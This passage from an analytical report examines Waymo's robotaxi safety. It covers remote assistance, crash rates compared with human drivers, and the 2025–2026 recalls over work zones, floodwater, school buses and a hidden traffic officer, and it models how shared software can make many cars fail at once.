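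Neither Waymo nor its competitors have published the rate. The Office of Senator Edward J. Markey's *Remote Back Seat Operators*, based on letters to seven companies in February 2026, found that all seven refused to disclose it. The rate would be very useful for judging coverage. If requests per mile fall while the ODD stays the same, the cars are probably meeting fewer scenarios they can't handle, or at least noticing fewer.

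Markey, a critic of the industry, also objects to the location of Waymo's agents, half of whom work abroad with local driving licences. Interaksyon's *Waymo defends use of remote assistance workers in US robotaxi operations* reports that Waymo's centres are in Arizona, Michigan and two cities in the Philippines, and that only the US-based team for crashes and other incidents can move a stopped vehicle. The average one-way delay is 150 milliseconds within the United States and 250 from abroad. At 50 km/h, a car travels 1.4 metres in the extra tenth of a second. This seems a minor concern for a car waiting at the kerb. Remote assistance is too slow for emergencies wherever the agents are, because a person needs several seconds to understand the scene.

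More seriously, the agent can be wrong. The report cites an NTSB finding that a Waymo car illegally passed a stopped school bus after relying on incorrect information from an agent, although all seven companies told Markey's office that their cars would ignore dangerous advice. The car requests help because it can't interpret the scene, so it is poorly placed to check the answer.

### Crash rates within Waymo's domain

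Waymo's driverless taxis have a good safety record, even if novelty detection is unreliable and coverage incomplete. In *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks*, a peer-reviewed study, Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues (2025) compared 56.7 million miles driven by the company's driverless cars with human driving in the same areas. The cars had 79% fewer crashes with injuries, a figure that Waymo repeated to Claims Journal (*Wyamos Are Way Safer Than Human Drivers, IIHS Finds*, 2026).

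Waymo has since extended the comparison to 271.3 million driverless miles, up to June 2026, using the same methods. The table shows the number of crashes that average human drivers would have had over that distance and the number Waymo had, regardless of fault. The 95% intervals are calculated from these counts, with the human figure taken as exact.

| Crashes | Human benchmark | Waymo | Reduction | 95% interval |
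|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 58 | 3 | 95% | 85% to 99% |
| Any injury | 1,024 | 183 | 82% | 79% to 85% |
| – between vehicles at intersections | 404 | 15 | 96% | 94% to 98% |
| – pedestrians | 93 | 7 | 93% | 84% to 97% |
| – cyclists | 65 | 9 | 86% | 74% to 94% |
| – motorcyclists | 43 | 8 | 82% | 63% to 92% |
| – one vehicle running into another from behind | 169 | 88 | 48% | 36% to 58% |

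Rear-end crashes fell the least and now make up almost half of Waymo's injury crashes, compared with a sixth of those in the human benchmark. The Waymo was probably the car in front in most of them. Streetsblog USA (2026) reports, from separate research, that Waymos rear-ended other vehicles 91% less often than human drivers did. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) compares the mix of crash types across all companies that report to the US regulator. It doesn't use mileage, so it can't measure rates, but its results are consistent with those of Kusano and colleagues.

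These figures cover every scenario the cars met, including those nobody had listed, in roughly the proportions in which they occur, so they set an upper limit on the injury risk from gaps in coverage on these streets. Waymo had 0.67 injury crashes per million miles from all causes. The invented fleet in the Good–Turing example had 1.2 injuries per million miles from new kinds of scenario alone, so Waymo must either meet new kinds less often or handle them much better, possibly by stopping.

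An automated car can be low-risk even if its training data doesn't cover every situation, because most human crashes happen in familiar scenarios, such as when somebody looks at a phone, drives too fast or misjudges a gap at a junction. A system that is never drunk or distracted can avoid most of these crashes and still handle unfamiliar situations, such as a film crew or a burst water main, worse than a person would.

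The record covers only surface streets in cities with little or no snow. Waymo considers the mileage too small to draw a conclusion about deaths. Even if none of its cars had been in a fatal crash, 271.3 million miles would fall just short of the 275 million that Kalra and Paddock's test requires. Quartz (2026) notes that analysts have also pointed to the restriction to pre-mapped urban roads. This limits what the figures show about other places, but doesn't make them less accurate for Phoenix.

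### How good is the human benchmark?

The comparison depends on an estimated human crash rate. Many people don't report minor crashes to the police, so Waymo assumes that 32% of human injury crashes are missing from police records and raises the benchmark accordingly. Without this correction, the benchmark falls from 3.77 to about 2.56 injury crashes per million miles, and Waymo's reduction shrinks from 82% to 74%.

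Waymo also adjusts the benchmark for the parts of each city where its cars drive most, since crash rates vary between neighbourhoods. San Francisco's adjusted benchmark is 6.71 injury crashes per million miles, over three times Phoenix's 1.95. Measured against Phoenix's benchmark, Waymo's reduction in San Francisco would be 66% instead of 90%. The conclusion holds under both changes, but the percentage depends on the method.

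In *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (IIHS, 2026), researchers at the independent Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS) reviewed the reports companies had filed from 2021 to 2024 and judged which crashes a reasonable person would have reported to the police. Only 22% of the 736 crashes qualified. Waymo's cars had 64 of these crashes in about 50 million driverless miles, 68% fewer per mile than human drivers, with an interval of 59% to 75% that accounts only for counting error. Their injury crash rate was 81% lower, close to Waymo's own result.

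Results varied widely by city. IIHS found that Waymo had 76% fewer crashes in Phoenix, 71% fewer in Los Angeles and 35% fewer in San Francisco, but 4% more in Austin, where the sample was small. Streetsblog USA suggests that the smaller reduction in San Francisco may reflect inconsistencies in what counts as reportable to the police. If so, the injury figures are safer to rely on, because injuries are harder to overlook than minor damage.

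Another criticism is that the average human driver is too low a standard, because the average includes people who are drunk, exhausted or texting, and old cars without modern safety systems. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) summarises a study of liability claims over 25.3 million Waymo miles, in which injury claims were 92% lower than for all human-driven cars and 90% lower than for the newest ones. The age of the cars therefore accounts for very little of the difference. No equivalent comparison exists for sober, attentive drivers because, as Waymo points out, nobody knows how many miles people drive in that state.

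### Tesla's wider domain

Tesla lets owners use Full Self-Driving (Supervised) on most kinds of road and in most weather, and expects the driver to notice when the system meets a situation it can't handle. This gives Tesla recordings from a far wider range of places than Waymo has, but it relies largely on a person to detect unfamiliar scenarios, which is the weakness that the Tempe crash exposed.

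In October 2024, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US regulator of vehicle safety, opened an investigation into the system after four crashes in which the car had entered an area where sun glare, fog or airborne dust reduced visibility. One of the crashes killed a pedestrian. NHTSA wanted to know whether the system could detect such conditions and respond appropriately. Glare and fog are well-known hazards to engineers. A taxi service whose ODD excluded dense fog would still have to detect it and then pull over, whereas a supervised system can continue and rely on its driver.

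Tesla's robotaxis have no driver to rely on. Their fallback is broader than Waymo's in one respect: Tesla told Senator Markey's office that its remote staff can take control of a car and drive it at up to 10 mph. This could free a stranded car when advice alone wouldn't help, but it also makes delay more important, and Tesla gave Markey no figures for its delays. The Los Angeles Times reports that NHTSA opened an investigation into Tesla's Cybercab one day after its launch in Austin. That was too early for the investigation to be based on much experience with the car, so it isn't evidence of a high crash rate.

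Such evidence would be easy to produce in either direction. Human drivers have about 3.25 injury crashes per million miles on the streets where Waymo drives in Austin. By the rule of three, about 920,000 driverless miles without an injury crash would show with 95% confidence that a robotaxi was no worse. A fleet of 100 cars, each driving 150 miles a day, would cover that distance in about two months. But companies have to report only their crashes, not their mileage. IIHS found that only Waymo published its driverless miles, so it could not calculate a crash rate for any other company.

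## Waymo's recalls of 2025 and 2026: scenarios that were missed or mishandled

In the United States, a manufacturer that finds a safety defect in its vehicles must report it to NHTSA and remedy it. Waymo seldom has to bring cars into a garage for a recall, because it owns its robotaxis and can send them new software or change where and when they drive. The cars run much the same software, so a recall usually covers most of the fleet even if only a few cars have made the mistake. The table lists five recalls that Waymo filed between December 2025 and November 2026.

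| Recall | Filed | Vehicles | Problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25E084 | December 2025 | 3,067 | Driving on while a school bus was still stopped with its lights flashing |
| 26E026 | May 2026 | 3,791 | Slowing down but not stopping for floodwater on faster roads |
| 26E035 | June 2026 | 3,871 | Entering freeway work zones |
| 26E086 | November 2026 | 4,488 | Entering closed freeway lanes |
| 26E087 | November 2026 | 4,488 | Moving off after losing sight of an officer who had stopped the car |

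Waymo's explanations in these filings cover what the cars did and often why, but not the training data. Blaming a gap in the data is therefore an inference. Waymo's developers may not have known about a scenario, or may have known about it but had too few examples. The software may also have recognised the scenario and responded wrongly. Even then, more examples of the right response might have helped if the software had learned its response from data.

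All of these scenarios were known in broad terms. Driving handbooks cover roadworks, flooded roads, school buses and police officers directing traffic. But recalls are a biased sample, because if a car meets a scenario nobody has listed and waits safely until it has passed, there is usually no defect to report. The filings therefore show what kinds of failure led to a recall, but not how often Waymo's cars meet unknown scenarios.

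### Freeway work zones

In November 2025, Waymo started offering driverless freeway trips in Phoenix, Los Angeles and the San Francisco Bay Area, according to CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*. The following spring, some of the cars drove into work zones. Waymo describes these incidents in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026).

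On 11 April 2026, a Waymo car in Phoenix drove past ramp closure signs and into a freeway work zone. Five more cars did the same on 19 April. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had improved how the cars detected and responded to closures. On 18 May, seven cars in the Bay Area drove between the cones marking a closed lane and entered lanes with active construction. Waymo restricted freeway driving again the next day.

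Elliot Slade told CBS News that in May a Waymo carrying him and his fiancée drove through a work zone with police chasing it. He remembered signs, lights and police in the distance, "and it sped up". The car eventually left the freeway and pulled into a residential neighbourhood.

On 8 June, Waymo decided to recall the 3,871 cars that could drive on freeways without a human driver. It was the company's sixth recall, according to The Next Web's *Waymo issues its sixth recall after robotaxis drove into highway construction zones*.

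Waymo said that in the May events the software had failed to recognise the construction zone, had put too much weight on avoiding other freeway hazards, or both. Waymo didn't say which hazards, or how many of the seven cars each cause applied to.

A simplified planner illustrates the second cause. Many planners add up penalties for each possible path and take the one with the lowest total. Suppose braking hard in fast traffic adds 8 points and crossing a line of cones adds 5. The planner will then drive through a gap in the cones, even if the car has recognised every cone. Raising the cone penalty to 50 would prevent this without any new recordings, as long as the penalty for hitting something is still far higher. Waymo has not published how its planner sets such priorities, and the planner may have learned some of them from data.

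Too little training data could explain the first cause. Work zones vary a great deal, and the planners that Ghosh and colleagues tested did badly in them even when given the exact position of every cone. The Phoenix events differ slightly because those closures were planned in advance. The cars failed to recognise the signs, but Waymo could also have kept the cars away with an up-to-date list of closures, which requires no machine learning.

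### The June update

Waymo began updating its cars with the remedy on 16 June and sent NHTSA the first version of its report the next day. It began to resume freeway driving on 25 June, had updated every driverless car by 29 June and amended the report on 2 July. Passengers may have noticed the return to freeways later, since *Waymos are starting to run on freeways again* (Holt, 2026) reported it on 29 July.

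The new software addressed both stated causes by recognising freeway work zones better and giving them more weight relative to other hazards. It also made a car slow down and respond better to emergency vehicles when the car detected that it might be in a work zone. Outside the software, Waymo improved how it identified planned closures and gave its remote assistance staff more ways to help a car that had entered one.

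Slowing down is a sensible fallback because the car only has to suspect that it is in a work zone. But a car that misses the cones and signs entirely will keep driving at full speed, and the improved response to emergency vehicles won't apply either.

### Eleven more events

Waymo's cars were involved in eight more closed-lane incidents between 1 October and 6 November, according to recall documents cited in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026). On 5 November, three cars entered a stretch of US Route 101 near Burlingame that was closed for roadworks, according to Rzeczpospolita's *Policja spowalniała ruch. Robotaksówka Waymo próbowała ominąć radiowozy*. The next day, on Interstate 280 in San Francisco, a car tried to pass California Highway Patrol vehicles that were running a traffic break to hold cars back. It briefly drove onto the shoulder before police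 blocked its way.

Waymo tightened the limits on its freeway driving on 6 November, but three more incidents followed on 9 November. On 11 November, California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) barred Waymo's driverless cars from all the state's freeways, calling them an "imminent hazard to public safety" because they had repeatedly entered work zones where people were working. The DMV made the order public on 17 November and noted that the latest incidents had happened despite an earlier restriction and the corrective actions taken after May.

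Waymo then suspended freeway rides in the five of its 13 operating areas that had them (Aguilar Prieto, 2026, *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*). On 19 November it filed recall 26E086, which covered 4,488 vehicles, apparently the entire fleet. At the end of the month it was still working on a remedy and keeping the cars off freeways.

Waymo describes the circumstances of these events as unusual and reports that none of the 11 caused a collision or an injury. Entering a closed lane doesn't necessarily lead to harm, since the cars could presumably still detect workers and vehicles and brake for them. But 11 events are too few to establish that such entries are safe. Even if 24% of entries led to a collision, there would be a 5% chance of seeing none in 11. The true uncertainty is larger, because cars that enter the same closure within a short time don't provide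 independent evidence. Waymo's good crash record doesn't establish that these entries are safe either, because the published comparison with human drivers covers only surface streets.

The October and November events are harder to classify than those in May, because the press reports describe only a few in detail. If most of them involved cones and signs like those in May, the update did not generalise well enough to other work zones. If they involved new arrangements, Waymo may be in the situation Koopman warned about, where developers fix one surprise and then meet another. The reports mention no events between late June and October. Either the update worked on that summer's roadworks, or the cars drove few freeway miles at first.

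The traffic break looks like a different problem. The car may well have recognised the patrol cars as vehicles, or even as police, but not recognised that overtaking them was forbidden. Waymo's June update improved the response to emergency vehicles for cars that detected a possible work zone. If there were no cones on that part of Interstate 280, the improvement may not have applied. Traffic breaks are also much rarer than roadworks, so too little training data is a plausible explanation, although Waymo hasn't confirmed it.

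### What evidence could lift the ban

The DMV will review the restriction once Waymo provides evidence that its cars can detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other roadway situations. Waymo is still testing on freeways with specialists at the wheel, so it can collect some of this evidence there.

Visits to work zones are more informative here than freeway miles. By the rule of three, if test cars passed 300 different work zones and the specialist never had to prevent a mistake, Waymo could claim with 95% confidence that its cars mishandle at most 1 in 100. At that rate, a fleet that passed 500 work zones a day could still enter five of them each day, so the DMV might reasonably ask for more visits. Showing a rate below 1 in 10,000 would take about 30,000 visits, and Waymo would probably have to rely on simulation as well.

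"Other roadway situations" can't be tested this way because nobody has a list of them. The DMV will have to decide how much evidence about work zones and emergency vehicles is enough to trust the cars in those situations too.

### An officer hidden by traffic

On 8 May 2026, a Waymo was in a collision at a junction where officers were directing traffic by hand. AutoSpies' *Waymo Recalls Its ENTIRE Robotaxi Fleet* gives the fullest account, based on the company's filing. The car stopped when an officer signalled it to, but cross-traffic then briefly blocked the car's view of the officer. The junction looked clear, so the car moved forward and collided with a vehicle that came out from behind a large obstruction.

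The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control* confirms that the car had followed the officer's directions before something obstructed its view. The car had therefore recognised the officer and interpreted the signal correctly, but it did not retain the instruction once its view was blocked. A human driver assumes that an officer hidden by a passing lorry is still there and that the instruction still applies.

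The error resembles the one in Tempe, where Uber's software discarded an object's history whenever it changed the object's class. Both systems stopped using information that they needed a moment later. Waymo hasn't explained how its software lost the instruction. The car may have responded only to officers it could see, or relied on a short stretch of recent sensor data.

A checklist of scenarios could easily have missed this failure. A developer who tested "officer stops traffic" would have seen the car stop and marked the test as passed. The failure also required a vehicle to pass between the car and the officer, and probably a long enough interruption. Officers stopping traffic and vehicles passing in front of them are both common at busy junctions, but the combination may still have been rare in Waymo's data, so the case could reflect too few examples as well as a wrong response.

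The obvious fix is for the car to keep following the officer's last signal until the officer gives another one. But if the officer walks away or starts directing a different lane while out of view, the car could wait indefinitely and block the junction. The software therefore has to determine when an instruction has expired, which depends on what the officer is trying to do. Waiting too long is still much safer than moving off too early, and the car can request remote assistance while it is stopped.

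Waymo began sending out an update in mid-September, about four months after the collision, and finished on 6 November. According to AutoSpies, the filing appeared only later in November partly because Waymo and NHTSA had been discussing how robotaxis should handle manual traffic control.

### A flooded road

The flood recall is the clearest case of a car recognising a hazard and responding wrongly. On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo came to a flooded stretch of a 40 mph (64 km/h) road. Waymo says in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) that the car detected water that might be too deep to drive through, slowed down and carried on.

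A car should slow down for a large puddle and stop if the water is too deep. But its sensors mainly measure the water's surface, and a shallow puddle can look much like a deep one, so the software has to decide under uncertainty. If driving into deep water is 1,000 times as harmful as stopping unnecessarily, the car should stop whenever the chance that the water is too deep is more than about 1 in 1,000. A car that slows but never stops is behaving as if deep water were much less likely, or much less harmful, than that.

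Stopping on faster roads is also risky. Waymo's report describes the defect only on "higher speed roadways", which fits this explanation, but the company did not state why the software continued. More recordings of floods might have helped the car estimate the depth, but they would not have been necessary if the developers had programmed it to stop when in doubt.

Waymo responded the same day with weather controls and map changes that kept its cars off faster roads when and where flooding was more likely. This was a sensible temporary measure, since staff can follow a forecast more easily than a car can measure water on the road. But in May, CBS News reports, Waymo paused its service in Georgia and Texas because robotaxis were entering flooded streets. Those may have been slower streets that the recall did not cover, or the water may have appeared where neither the forecast nor the maps showed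 a risk.

The recall report left the permanent remedy open. In its acknowledgement, NHTSA told Waymo to submit an amended report describing it.

### School buses

In the United States, drivers generally have to stop for a school bus with its red lights flashing and stop arm out, and wait until the lights are off and the arm is back in. From September 2025, some Waymo cars stopped or slowed for a bus and then drove on too early. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), Waymo traced this to two software features that interacted badly.

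An older feature was meant to keep the cars from holding up "priority vehicles", such as public buses and school buses. A software release dated 20 August changed how the cars predicted what other road users intended to do. With the new predictions, a car waiting for a school bus sometimes calculated that it was in the way of the bus or another priority vehicle, and the older feature then made it move off.

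The cars identified the school bus and stopped for it, but then applied the wrong rule, so training the detector on more pictures of buses would not have helped. More coverage in testing might have helped. If engineers had run the new software on recordings of long waits behind school buses, they might well have seen the car pull away. The case also illustrates a warning in TR 5469, the technical report on functional safety, that a change made for one purpose can alter a system's behaviour elsewhere.

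Waymo's monitoring picked up the first known event on 22 September, when a car slowed to 5 mph and then continued. Its engineers found the cause in October, and the company updated all 3,067 affected cars between 5 and 17 November. Waymo knew of 12 citations linked to the fault and no collisions. It also noted that the cars' ability to detect and avoid people remained fully functional as they passed the buses. Even so, a child may step out from behind a bus too late for any car to stop, which is why the law requires drivers to wait.

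### Why "most incidents came after the fix" is not the whole answer

On 9 November 2026, NHTSA opened a recall query, RQ26006, to find out whether the update had worked. The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* reports that the query covers 2,895 vehicles and that most of the incidents NHTSA had identified happened after Waymo said it had completed the remedy. Waymo replied that it had made significant improvements and had received no citations since March 2026.

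Both statements can be true. The faulty software was in wide use for about nine weeks, while nearly a year passed between the end of the update and NHTSA's announcement. If, for example, there were 25 incidents in the first period and 35 in the second, most would have happened after the fix, but the weekly rate would have fallen from 2.8 to 0.7. Nobody outside Waymo and NHTSA can tell whether this happened without the dates of the incidents and the number of buses the cars met.

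Waymo's figure has its own weakness, because a citation requires somebody to record the violation and act on it. The event on 22 September led to no citation. The period since March also includes a couple of summer months when most American schools are closed and few school buses are on the road. Still, if the earlier problem had continued unchanged into the autumn term, it would probably have led to some citations.

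Even if the incidents continued at a high rate, the update may have corrected the fault it was written for. Cars can pass school buses for other reasons, such as failing to detect the stop arm from an unusual angle. The first incident that led NHTSA to investigate in 2025 involved a car that came out of a side street to the right of the bus and passed in front of it. Remote assistance can also be at fault. In one case, the NTSB found that an agent had given a Waymo incorrect information. NHTSA intends to determine the causes of the later incidents but has not yet done so.

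The violations were serious in either case. The Austin school district documented 19, including one in which a car stopped briefly, then drove on while a student was crossing the street. Schools in Atlanta recorded six more.

### When many cars fail together

Of the 13 work-zone entries that Waymo dated in its June recall report, 12 took place on two days. Fleets that share software are generally prone to such clusters, which engineers call correlated failures. A lane closure with a confusing gap in its cones might mislead a few human drivers, while the others hesitate or follow the traffic. If Waymo's software misreads the closure, every Waymo that arrives is likely to make the same mistake until somebody closes the gap or the company takes its cars off the road.

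Correlation does not change the average in the risk formula, but it changes how the failures are spread over time. Suppose each of 1,000 cars has a 1% chance of getting stuck on any day. If the cars fail independently, about 10 get stuck each day, and usually between 4 and 16. If they all fail for the same reason, there may be no trouble for 99 days and 1,000 stranded cars on the hundredth. A city and a remote assistance centre can easily handle 10 stranded cars a day, but they can't handle 1,000 at once.

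In December 2025, a power cut in San Francisco put traffic lights out of action, and CBS News reported that robotaxis shut down during the outage. A dark traffic light is a well-known scenario, and one car that stops at a junction and requests remote help causes little trouble. The outage put many cars in that position at once, which strained remote assistance.

Suppose 1,000 robotaxis are driving in a city without working traffic lights. Each car reaches a dark junction every 2 minutes of driving and requests help at one junction in five, or once every 10 minutes of driving. Waymo later reported having about 70 agents on duty for its whole fleet. If 70 agents each take one minute per request, they can answer 70 requests a minute. With no waiting, the fleet would send about 91 a minute, so a queue forms. The queue grows until enough cars are waiting to reduce new requests to 70 a minute.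 By then, each car is stopped for 4.3 minutes for every 10 minutes of driving, and about 300 cars are stopped at any moment.

If the cars asked for help at only one junction in ten, the agents could keep up and about 48 cars would be stopped. Halving how often the cars ask for help therefore reduces the number of stopped cars by more than four-fifths. The real outage was certainly messier, because stopped cars block other cars, including other robotaxis, and agents need longer when a junction is chaotic. But the calculation shows why a level of caution that works well on an ordinary day can stop a fleet in a blackout.

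A test of one car at one dark junction could not have revealed this, because the car might respond well and the problem would appear only when hundreds of cars needed help from a limited number of agents. The missing scenario was the state of the whole fleet. Once developers think of such an event, they can simulate it, and they can prepare extra staff, allow the cars to cross dark junctions without asking, or suspend the service early. Letting the cars cross without asking is the most useful option for passengers, but it removes a human check at the junctions where other drivers are least predictable. Some of these events fall on known dates, such as San Francisco's Fourth of July fireworks, when CBS News also mentions traffic disruptions involving Waymo's cars.

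Shared software also has the advantage that one correction reaches every car. Waymo updated its fleet for the school-bus fault in 13 days, faster than anyone could retrain 3,000 human drivers. New faults spread just as fast, though companies can limit this by releasing software to a few cars first. Waymo's August release took until mid-September to reach most of the fleet. The first known school-bus event came about a week later, so either the early cars had met too few stopped buses to reveal the fault, or nobody had noticed it.
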